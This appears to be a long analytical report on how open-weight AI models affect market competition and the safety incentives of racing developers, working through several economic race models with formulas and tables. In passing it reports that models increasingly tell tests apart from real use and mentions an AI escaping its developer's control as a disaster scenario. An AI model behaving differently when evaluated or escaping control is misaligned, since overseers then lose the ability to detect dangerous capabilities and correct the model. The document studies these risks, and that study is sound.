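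Critics can also object that nationality is a crude test of safety. A ban based on origin would exclude a well-made Chinese model and admit a carelessly made American one, whereas testing every model for insecure code would address the flaw directly. The chairs answer that ordinary evaluations may miss important differences. If they are right, origin is useful information even about a model that passes its tests. Neither a ban nor testing would stop a foreign hacker from downloading the same weights.

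*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supports the chairs and argues that companies and utilities ignore security to lower upfront costs. That is a reasonable argument for rules on systems whose failure would hurt the public, such as power grids, but a weaker one for restricting a chatbot that rebooks holidays. The bill of materials is easier to defend than the ban, since it would have revealed the origin of Composer 2 without forbidding anyone to use it. Anysphere has told the committees that it "plans to explore" phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, so political pressure may change what companies use even without a new law.

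### Why cheap models can coexist with concentrated supply

Competition between models can lower their prices without much affecting the price of the machines they run on. In the first section's example, a host pays $2.31 in machine rent for every million tokens it produces. If competition forces the host to sell them for $2.40, about 96 cents of every dollar from customers goes to the machine's owner, who has to buy chips. Cheaper tokens also encourage more use, which increases demand for machines and chips.

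In 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and three companies had 74 percent of the global cloud market. These shares, which the OECD takes from other researchers, are three years old and include uses other than AI. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, which few newcomers could match however cheap models become.

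High market shares don't prove that chip and cloud companies overcharge, and the OECD says the question needs further study. It worries more about vertical integration, where one company operates in several layers of the industry. Suppose a cloud company runs its own model for $1.50 per million tokens, sells it for $2.40, and also rents machines to a competing host. If it raises the rent so that the host's cost goes from $2.31 to $2.50, the host loses money at the going price while the cloud company still earns 90 cents. This is profitable only if the host can't rent elsewhere and the cloud company's extra sales are worth more than the lost rent. The rapid growth in the number of hosts on OpenRouter suggests that most could find machines, at least through 2025.

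Bundling may be a more practical tactic. A company that sells office software can include its model in the subscription, so a customer saves nothing by choosing a cheaper model. The OECD also expects that security worries about AI agents could lead customers to buy models and protection together, which would favour the largest firms.

Open weights can strengthen a cloud company. When Meta opened Llama 2 to commercial use in 2023, Microsoft supported it even though it had invested in OpenAI. A spokesperson said that offering a choice of models would help make Microsoft's cloud the usual place for AI work.

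### Selective access to the strongest models

A developer can also keep its best model from most customers. The OECD warns that such selective access may favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. For example, a bank that can use a stronger model to find flaws in its software gets a head start over a smaller bank that has to wait, even if the developer has a good safety reason for limiting access.

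Open-weight competition can shorten that head start. The House chairs describe a judgement that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release in the spring of 2026. Five months later, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That fits the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, cited by Hedlin, that in July the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber capabilities. This catching up helps attackers as well as the smaller bank, and a head start of a few months may still be long enough for favoured customers to win business that they keep.

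### How NTIA's forecast has held up

In 2024 NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the developers of advanced models, because training such models takes so much computing power. It expected a greater effect on applications, where many companies could build on a few published models.

Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor confirm that application companies use open weights heavily, but not that applications have become more competitive, since Airbnb and DoorDash were already large when they adopted open weights. Cursor is a better example of increased competition, because Kimi's weights let it sell its own model instead of only reselling OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But Cursor's developer soon lost its independence, when Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 at a value of $60 billion.

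NTIA underestimated how much open weights would affect leading developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to Claude Opus 5.5 on general tests, and open weights very likely contributed to the 2026 price cuts on the cheapest closed models. NTIA's reasoning about computing power has held up better than its forecast. The competitive pressure came from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba that could pay for large training runs, and downloading their models doesn't give anyone else the means to train a successor.

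NTIA also warned that open weights could make a market look more diverse than it is. The 150,000 published variants of Qwen all descend from Alibaba's models, so a flaw in one of those models could appear in thousands of products under other names. A customer who switches from one variant to another may still rely on Alibaba's training, and quite possibly on the same Nvidia chips.

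## Why more competitors can mean less safety

Customers gained as the number of developers on the OECD's frontier rose from two to eight. But most economic models of a race to build a dangerous technology predict that extra competitors make the race less safe, because each firm has more reason to hurry or skimp on precautions. The prediction depends on assumptions about how a firm wins, what causes a disaster and who suffers from it. Nobody has estimated these models from data on real developers, so they are more useful for predicting the direction of an incentive than its size.

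They also assume an extra reward for the developer that wins commercial leadership. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that losing time to safety work hurts a developer only if arriving first brings a lasting advantage, such as customers who find it hard to switch or an early claim on scarce chips and researchers. Latecomers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and know more about the market and its regulation. If the advantage of being first is weak, developers have little reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

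Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months, so a technical lead does not last long. But many customers stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a cheaper rival had overtaken it, which suggests a commercial lead can last longer.

### A race won by cutting corners

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

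A disaster leaves every team with 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At *e* = 0.4, a team considers a rival's success 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Between companies, *e* can measure how much a firm loses by coming second. The disaster can also be something less than the end of the world. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out that an accident followed by a complete ban on the technology would also leave every firm with nothing.

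In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. With *n* equal teams that happens 1/*n* of the time, so the cost is ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

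s = μ / (e × n)

up to the maximum of 1. The number of teams enters through the cost. A team in a field of ten expects to win only a tenth of the time, so its own carelessness rarely catches up with it. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and five choose *s* = 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

The results change when teams know more. The next table uses the model's formulas with enmity set to its maximum of 1. When μ is 2, a team can make up for a large gap in capability by taking fewer precautions, but when μ is 10, capability matters much more than precautions in deciding the winner.

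| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. This exception is less relevant to AI developers because they know a good deal about each other's models from public tests, although they keep unreleased models secret.

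The table also shows that it can be dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities. When they all do, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks to stay ahead.

### When a small lead is not decisive

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds luck to a race between two competitors. A lead raises the chance of winning, and a number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, determines by how much. A competitor whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 73 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5 and a 98 percent chance when *m* is 20.

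Decisive races are more dangerous under most of the conditions studied, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. A race may be decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, so that the developer with the most chips reliably wins. It is less decisive if nobody knows which line of research will work.

Knowing a rival's capability has two opposing effects. Competitors that learn they are far apart can relax, since the one behind has little chance and the one ahead has little to fear, but those that learn they are close cut corners on safety to get in front. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is lower, the first is often stronger, and it is safer for competitors to know each other's capabilities than only their own. In one of the simulations, the switch comes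 at an *m* of about 6, where a competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time.

Emery and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. This makes the race more dangerous because the loser is usually the weaker competitor, which has cut more corners, and because each side can leave some of the safety work to the other. The AI market looks more like this version than the original one, because developers that fall behind keep selling their models. A careless developer's model can help someone attack a hospital's computers even if another developer is ahead.

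### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In these models, each added competitor is a new team with its own capability. In practice, an extra developer may draw on the same investors, chips and researchers as the others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, start from this case of shared resources. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom" but slows the firm down.

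When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed. The same happens in a much simpler example than theirs. Each firm has an equal share of the pool, and its chance of winning is proportional to the amount it puts into speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its resources it put into speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 1 in a disaster.

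| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff from racing | Payoff from dropping out while rivals race on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

A firm with one competitor already wins half the time, so taking more risk endangers a valuable position. If there are ten firms, each wins only a tenth of the time, so it has less to protect, and most of what it could win would come from its rivals.

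With four firms, the expected payoff is negative, so all of them would be better off if nobody built the technology. They race anyway, because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if a rival causes a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size in their full model, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they race at an expected loss. Dziuda explains in a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms hit by a disaster either way "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

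*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stronger version of this result in a model of when to deploy AGI. In the model, a catastrophe harms a firm equally whether the firm or its rival deploys first. That harm therefore doesn't affect whether the firm prefers to go first, and a larger catastrophe does not deter the race. This conclusion is too strong if a firm can make its own system safer than its rival's, because the risk would then be lower if that firm won.

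In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, it also lowers the risk of disaster once AGI arrives, but above that size it raises the risk. The Harris School's summary attributes the lower risk to firms having room to work on both safety and new capabilities.

Timing probably explains why the effect changes direction. More resources bring AGI closer even if no firm changes how it divides them. When there are few firms, each expects to gain from AGI's arrival, so an earlier date improves its position and gives it less reason to gamble on getting there first. When there are many, each expects to lose unless it wins, so an earlier date makes winning more urgent. Limiting every developer's chips could therefore make a two-firm race slower but more dangerous when it ends, whereas it would make a crowded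 race both slower and safer.

A fixed pool is a strong assumption for the present market, because the largest technology companies have been increasing their investment quickly. An entrant that brings its own money doesn't reduce what the others can spend on safety, though it still competes with them for the prize.

### When a developer accepts another month of delay

Delay is also a form of safety investment, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month's delay must improve safety before a competing developer will accept it. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a constant share of its computing to making its model more capable, always devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest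 to serve customers. Moving more slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means more months with models that are already dangerous.

A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all of them. If there is none, one developer wins the prize, and an earlier arrival improves its odds. The condition uses five symbols:

- *V* is the value of a month, meaning how much the industry's total hazard falls if every developer takes a month longer.
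- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the percentage by which a reward loses value if it comes a month later.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake. It equals Π/(Π + *N* × *B*), where Π is the prize and *B* is what each developer is worth even if it doesn't win.

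If one developer takes a month longer while the others keep to their dates, it reduces only its own part of the hazard. If all *N* developers are equal, the industry's hazard falls by *V*/*N*.

The delay has two costs. One is the discount rate, *r*. The other is a lower chance of winning. Equal developers each win with probability 1/*N*, and at that point a month's delay lowers the probability by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying by Π gives the loss in money. The developer's total expected value is Π/*N* + *B*, so as a fraction of that value the loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. The developer accepts the delay if

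V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's main values (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month (3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%).

The threshold is far lower under a common rule that binds every competing developer. If they all wait a month, nobody's chance of winning changes and the hazard from the whole industry falls by *V*. The only loss comes from discounting, so the delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is at least 0.25 percent. Racing developers therefore reject delays that would reduce the hazard by up to 33 times the minimum needed to justify a delay under a common rule.

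These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which isn't quite the same as probability. A total hazard of *H* corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 percent probability is a hazard of 1.39. Reducing that hazard by 0.083 lowers the probability to about 73 percent. Three racing developers would thus refuse a month's delay that reduced the probability of catastrophe by slightly less than two percentage points.

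### The hazard externality and the contest

The gap between 0.25 and 8.3 percent has two causes. A developer that slows down bears the whole loss from its delay but counts only a third of the benefit to the industry, because the other two developers receive the rest. This hazard externality raises the threshold from *r* to *Nr*, or from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points. One developer's gain in the contest is another's loss, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the extra haste.

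In these figures, the externality still triples the effect of the contest, because each developer weighs its full gain in the odds of winning against only a third of the hazard its speed creates. If each developer counted all of that hazard, the threshold would be *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or 2.75 percent.

Gan's calculations of the catastrophe probability show the same interaction. The probability is 75 percent with both forces present and 6 percent under a common rule. Removing only the contest lowers it to 12 percent, and removing only the externality lowers it to 33 percent. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, so neither figure alone fairly measures its importance.

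### Two, three and four developers

π falls as the number of developers rises, because the same prize is a smaller part of a larger total. Gan sets the prize at three times *B*, so π is 3/5 with two developers, 3/6 with three and 3/7 with four.

| Developers | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Threshold, per month | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
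| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.50 | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each new developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and this outweighs the fall in π. With four developers, all the computing power outside the fixed safety share goes to research, so customers get none. Under the common rule, capability research almost stops. The takeoff still ends after 69 months, but only because computing power doubles every six months in the model.

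**The catastrophe probabilities are assumptions in a scenario, or results calculated from them, not forecasts.** The 75 percent figure, the 18-month takeoff and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three racing developers spend half their computing on capability research, then chooses κ to produce that share. The 8.3 percent threshold therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race in such a dangerous situation, not how strongly real developers compete.

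With a catastrophe probability of 25 percent at full speed, the threshold for three developers falls to 1.7 percent, still about seven times the threshold under a common rule. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is only 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume an 18-month takeoff. If the probability at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, Gan's method doesn't work, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed research share, and the contest would explain none of the speed.

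### What happens when the assumptions change

Gan's model fixes the share of computing spent on safety at 5 percent, so it cannot show whether competition reduces safety spending. It does cover the other form of safety investment, delay. Letting developers choose the safety share wouldn't solve the problem, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. They would move the computing used to serve customers into safety without losing revenue, which real companies could not do.

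Gan instead tries higher safety shares for every developer. At 10 percent, the catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 67.5 percent, and at 25 percent it falls to 53.6 percent. Developers race faster in both cases because safer models make speed less dangerous, which offsets part of the benefit. They also speed up if the same safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would lower the probability to 63 percent if developers kept their speed, but with the faster race it falls only to 66 percent. Both results suggest that a developer's safety budget doesn't fully indicate the risk it creates.

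The lack of customer revenue matters more for the comparison with today's market. Anthropic and OpenAI take in billions of dollars every quarter, and they can't use the same chip for research and for serving customers at the same time. If taking a month longer let a developer earn extra customer profit equal to 1 percent of its total expected value, it would lose that much less by delaying. In Gan's condition, the threshold for three developers would drop by roughly 3 × 1 = 3 points, to 5.3 percent.

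Revenue can also have the opposite effect. A better model attracts customers as soon as it goes on sale, and a model usually stays among the best for its price for only a few months. If a month's delay cost the developer sales worth 1 percent of its value, the threshold would rise to 11.3 percent. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the developer is short of chips, as Moonshot was after launching Kimi K3, or short of customers.

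The effect of adding developers also depends on how their hazards add up. Gan's main version holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, regardless of the number of developers, so each one carries a smaller part as *N* grows. This helps isolate incentives, but a fourth developer training its own dangerous model might well add to the total. Gan therefore also tries a version in which each developer always carries a third of the original industry's hazard. The threshold then rises from 7.5 percent with two developers to a peak of 8.3 percent with three, before falling to 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Adding a fourth or fifth developer no longer makes each one race harder, but the total catastrophe probability still rises in Gan's calculations because there are more sources of hazard.

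*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses a different model, in which each firm decides how loosely to restrict its technology and looser restrictions make it stronger. A catastrophe follows if any firm passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so the risk depends only on the least careful firm. A firm that is stricter than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the firms end up with equally loose restrictions.

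Two competitors are the worst case in this model. In Polborn's example, winning is worth a tenth of what a firm would lose in a catastrophe, and a 1 percent advantage in strength improves a firm's odds of winning by about 35 percent. The formula gives a catastrophe probability of 42 percent with two firms, 39 percent with three, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. With more firms, a small increase in one firm's strength is less likely to make it the winner, but a catastrophe would harm it just as much.

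Polborn and Gan disagree mainly about how much danger a firm adds when it moves ahead of the others. In the main version of Gan's model, the firm adds only its own 1/*N* share of the hazard, which shrinks as the number of firms grows. In Polborn's model, it raises the risk for everyone by the full amount, however many rivals it has. Polborn's assumption suits a disaster that starts with whichever system has the fewest restrictions, such as an AI that escapes its developer's control. For harms that accumulate across products, such as hacking and fraud, adding up the risks from each developer is more natural.

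Even in Polborn's model, extra competitors are safe only if none of them values winning more than the existing firms do, because the firm that values winning most determines how careless the others become. If a third firm enters the example and values winning twice as much as the first two, the risk rises from 42 to 56 percent. These figures also describe the best outcome the firms can reach. It is always possible that they will all be completely reckless, since no firm can lower the risk by being careful alone.

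In the models so far, each firm chooses once, without seeing what its rivals do. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said publicly that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines such a situation with two firms that can stop for good at any time. A firm that expects its rival not to advance will continue only while the percentage gain in profits from further progress exceeds the added risk of disaster. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues beyond the point where the gain no longer exceeds the risk, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.

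If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped racing, the first to stop may fall further behind for a long time, and racing until disaster can become a stable outcome. Under some conditions on profits, faster detection rules this out, although each firm still prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model but not how fast it is training the next one, so the AI market is probably closer to the case where detection is slow.

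Developers in Gan's model also keep their research findings to themselves. If they all published every finding immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. A race to build the first system of some kind also differs from a race to release each new product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that in a product race, a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experience.

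Askell and colleagues raise the possibility that AI development has no finishing line and that companies try to stay ahead of one another indefinitely. The market described in earlier sections looks more like that, with new AI models every few months and no permanent winner. A developer loses less by falling behind on one release than by losing a whole race, so the prize assumed in the race models is probably too large for ordinary product releases. Developers that expect a decisive breakthrough could still act as though the prize were that large, and the pressure on safety would be strongest when several of them believed they were close to a breakthrough.

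## What open-weight rivals change in the race

The race models in the previous section treat all developers alike. A developer that publishes its weights affects the race differently from a closed one, because it gives customers a cheap substitute for its rivals' models and gives up control over its own model. It also shares some of its work with competitors, though much less than people might expect from the word "open".

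### Publishing findings and publishing weights

Gan works out what would happen if every developer immediately published its capability findings, the discoveries that make models stronger. All developers would build on the same knowledge and reach each new level of capability together. Their progress would depend on the average share of computing they put into capability research. In a field of three, a developer that raised its share by 3 percentage points would raise the average by 1 percentage point.

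Extra research by one developer would bring the arrival date forward by the same amount for its rivals as for itself. Its chance of winning the prize would stay at one in three however hard it worked, so the contest would no longer raise the threshold for accepting a month's delay. That change alone would lower it from 8.3 to 0.75 percent.

Shared findings also remove the hazard externality. When one of *N* developers does a little more research, the common arrival date moves by only 1/*N* as much as if all of them had done so, and the common hazard rises by only 1/*N* as much. The developer therefore compares *V*/*N* with *r*/*N*. The *N* cancels, and it accepts a month's delay if

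V ≥ r

This is the condition under a common rule, with a threshold of 0.25 percent. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent even without a speed limit.

In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start. With Gan's numbers, a three-month head start over two equal rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 to about 39 percent, and a one-year head start raises it to 55 percent. A developer can also keep some of its research private and gain by speeding up that part. Rivals may not notice for a while. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. Findings published for American competitors would also reach foreign ones, which Gan's model leaves out. A domestic agreement to share would need some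 way to include foreign developers or keep the findings from them.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal the methods used to make them. A rival that downloads Kimi K3 can run it and train it further, but can't tell from the weights which data Moonshot chose, which experiments failed or how to train a better successor. Moonshot therefore keeps whatever head start its methods give it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

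Gan's result supports sharing research among all the leading developers, but the leading closed developers publish neither the weights nor the full methods behind their best models. The result therefore gives little reason to think that today's open-weight releases slow the race.

### A smaller prize

Cheap substitutes could also slow the race by making it less valuable to win. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. They describe a growing fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' margins.

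In Gan's formula, a smaller prize makes developers more willing to wait. The main case sets the prize at three times *B*, the value of a developer that doesn't win, so π is 0.5. If cheap substitutes cut the prize to one times *B*, π falls to 0.25 and the threshold becomes

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.75% + 3.75% = 4.5%

Developers would then accept many delays that they reject when the threshold is 8.3 percent. They would put 8.4 percent of their computing into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe in the scenario would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

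This calculation assumes that open weights reduce only the prize, but they may also reduce the profits that developers earn without winning. The table applies the same formula to several combinations of the prize and the other value, both in the same units.

| Case | Developers | Prize | Other value of each | π | Threshold, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 8.3% |
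| Only the prize shrinks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.5% |
| The prize and the other value both halve | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 8.3% |
| Only the other value halves | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 10.8% |
| The prize shrinks and a fourth developer joins | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 5.5% |

Open-weight models could speed up the race if they mainly erode developers' everyday business, because a developer whose business is worth less has less to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to gamble on winning. The price cuts of 2026 suggest this is happening, since they were deepest for the cheapest models. If the prize is a decisive breakthrough such as AGI, today's open models may hardly reduce its value, because the winner wouldn't expect to compete with anything like Kimi.

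Some people also race for reasons other than profit. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu writes that other companies would carry on if he slacked off, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it to everyone. Lower profit margins would do little to weaken that motive.

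### A smaller safety budget

Lower profits could also leave developers with less money and time for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models client firms that negotiate fees with an AI provider. In this model, an open-weight alternative lowers the fees because clients have a better option if negotiations fail, but the provider invests as much in safety as before.

Suppose a client would pay $100 for a model with good safeguards and $80 for one without, and an open-weight alternative lets the client bargain $30 off either price. The provider then gets $70 with good safeguards or $50 without. The safeguards still bring in an extra $20, so they are worth adding if they cost less than $20.

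The argument is weaker when a developer has to pay for safety out of current profits or persuade investors to cover a loss. Some safety costs also stay the same when revenue falls. The first section's example, a week of testing on 100 eight-chip machines, costs $1.4 million. That is 1 percent of earnings for a model that brings in $140 million above its running costs, and 10 percent if competition cuts that amount to $14 million.

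Gan's model can't show how developers would divide a smaller budget. But if safety research yields knowledge a quarter more slowly, developers in the model put 95 percent of their computing into capability research, the most it allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 89 percent. Under Gan's assumptions, a developer would have to cut its safety share by three-quarters, from 5 percent to 1.25 percent, to slow learning that much, because half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns.

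On these numbers, the benefit of the smaller prize outweighs the harm from a moderate cut in safety research. However, Gan does not calculate the combined effect of the two changes, and assumes the relationship between safety spending and learning rather than measuring it.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make firms safer when there are few competitors, which is a reason to worry more about firms' budgets in that case. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Strong open-weight rivals do roughly the opposite, by adding competitors and reducing existing firms' income.

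### A shorter lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how quickly open-weight developers catch up. For each major release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index from Artificial Analysis to when the open weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no open-weight developer had released anything better.

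Raschka's earlier figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on December 1 and was 175 days behind. Other measures give somewhat longer gaps than Kimi's. Mozilla puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that agents can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in hacking ability. These comparisons all use models already on sale, so closed developers' lead is longer if they have stronger models they haven't released.

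A short lead limits how long a developer can delay and still recover its training costs. A developer that earns an extra $10 million a week from its lead, as in the earlier example, needs a ten-week lead to recover the cost of a $100 million training run. It could delay for 17 weeks if it had a 27-week lead, but only three weeks if it had a 13-week lead, which is about how far Kimi currently trails.

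This assumes that the followers arrive on the same date whatever the leader does, but their progress may depend on the leader's models. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A follower that learns from a rival's answers has to wait until the rival releases its new model, so a leader that delays a release would keep more of its lead than the example suggests. The essay *America First* starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the country could slow AI progress without China's agreement.

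For now, closed rivals put a tighter limit on how long a developer can delay than open-weight rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models within hours of each other in September, so neither could wait three months without falling behind the other. If the closed developers agreed to wait together, open-weight followers would become the main constraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, which is four to eight times the three-month lead over Kimi. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

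A longer lead would give the leader more room for delay, but the leader would have to use it that way. Anthropic has sketched a scenario in which tighter controls on chips, cloud access and distillation give American developers a lead of 12 to 24 months. Those controls would also protect Anthropic's business from its cheapest rivals. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

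Close followers can also make a leader hurry. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a race between product releases in which a firm whose rivals keep pace prefers to jump ahead or fall back rather than stay level, so the firms take turns in the lead. In the model, the lead changes eight to twelve times a year when a release costs little, and two or three times when it costs roughly ten times as much. Thorough testing adds to the cost of each release, so it might space releases out if every firm had to do it, but a firm that tested alone would miss its turn in the lead more often.

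Followers may take more risks than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this in a two-player game. The evidence is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of a short race in which the risk fell only on the player who took it. This pattern would matter most for open-weight developers, who are usually behind and can't take back a careless release.

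### Who looks after a published model

A closed developer can keep improving a model's safety after launch, which is valuable because testing before launch is unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. It also notes that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a closed developer discovers such a problem after launch, it can block the dangerous requests or withdraw the model.

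An open-weight developer can withdraw a model, see how people use it or replace it with a corrected version only on its own service. It can't do any of this for copies that others run, and whoever runs the weights can remove the safeguards. Companies that have adapted the model may keep using the old version for years. Qwen has 150,000 published variants, so Alibaba could not find all the users who would need a fix.

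Publishing a model's weights also weakens the developer's financial reason to keep working on safety. In the first section's example, a $10 million safeguard prevented $50 million of damage, of which $5 million would have fallen on the developer. If other hosts handle two-thirds of the model's use, the safeguard might save the developer only about $1.7 million, though it would benefit everyone else as much as before. Safety work done before release is better value for society, because an improvement to the weights is included in every copy and lasts until someone undoes it.

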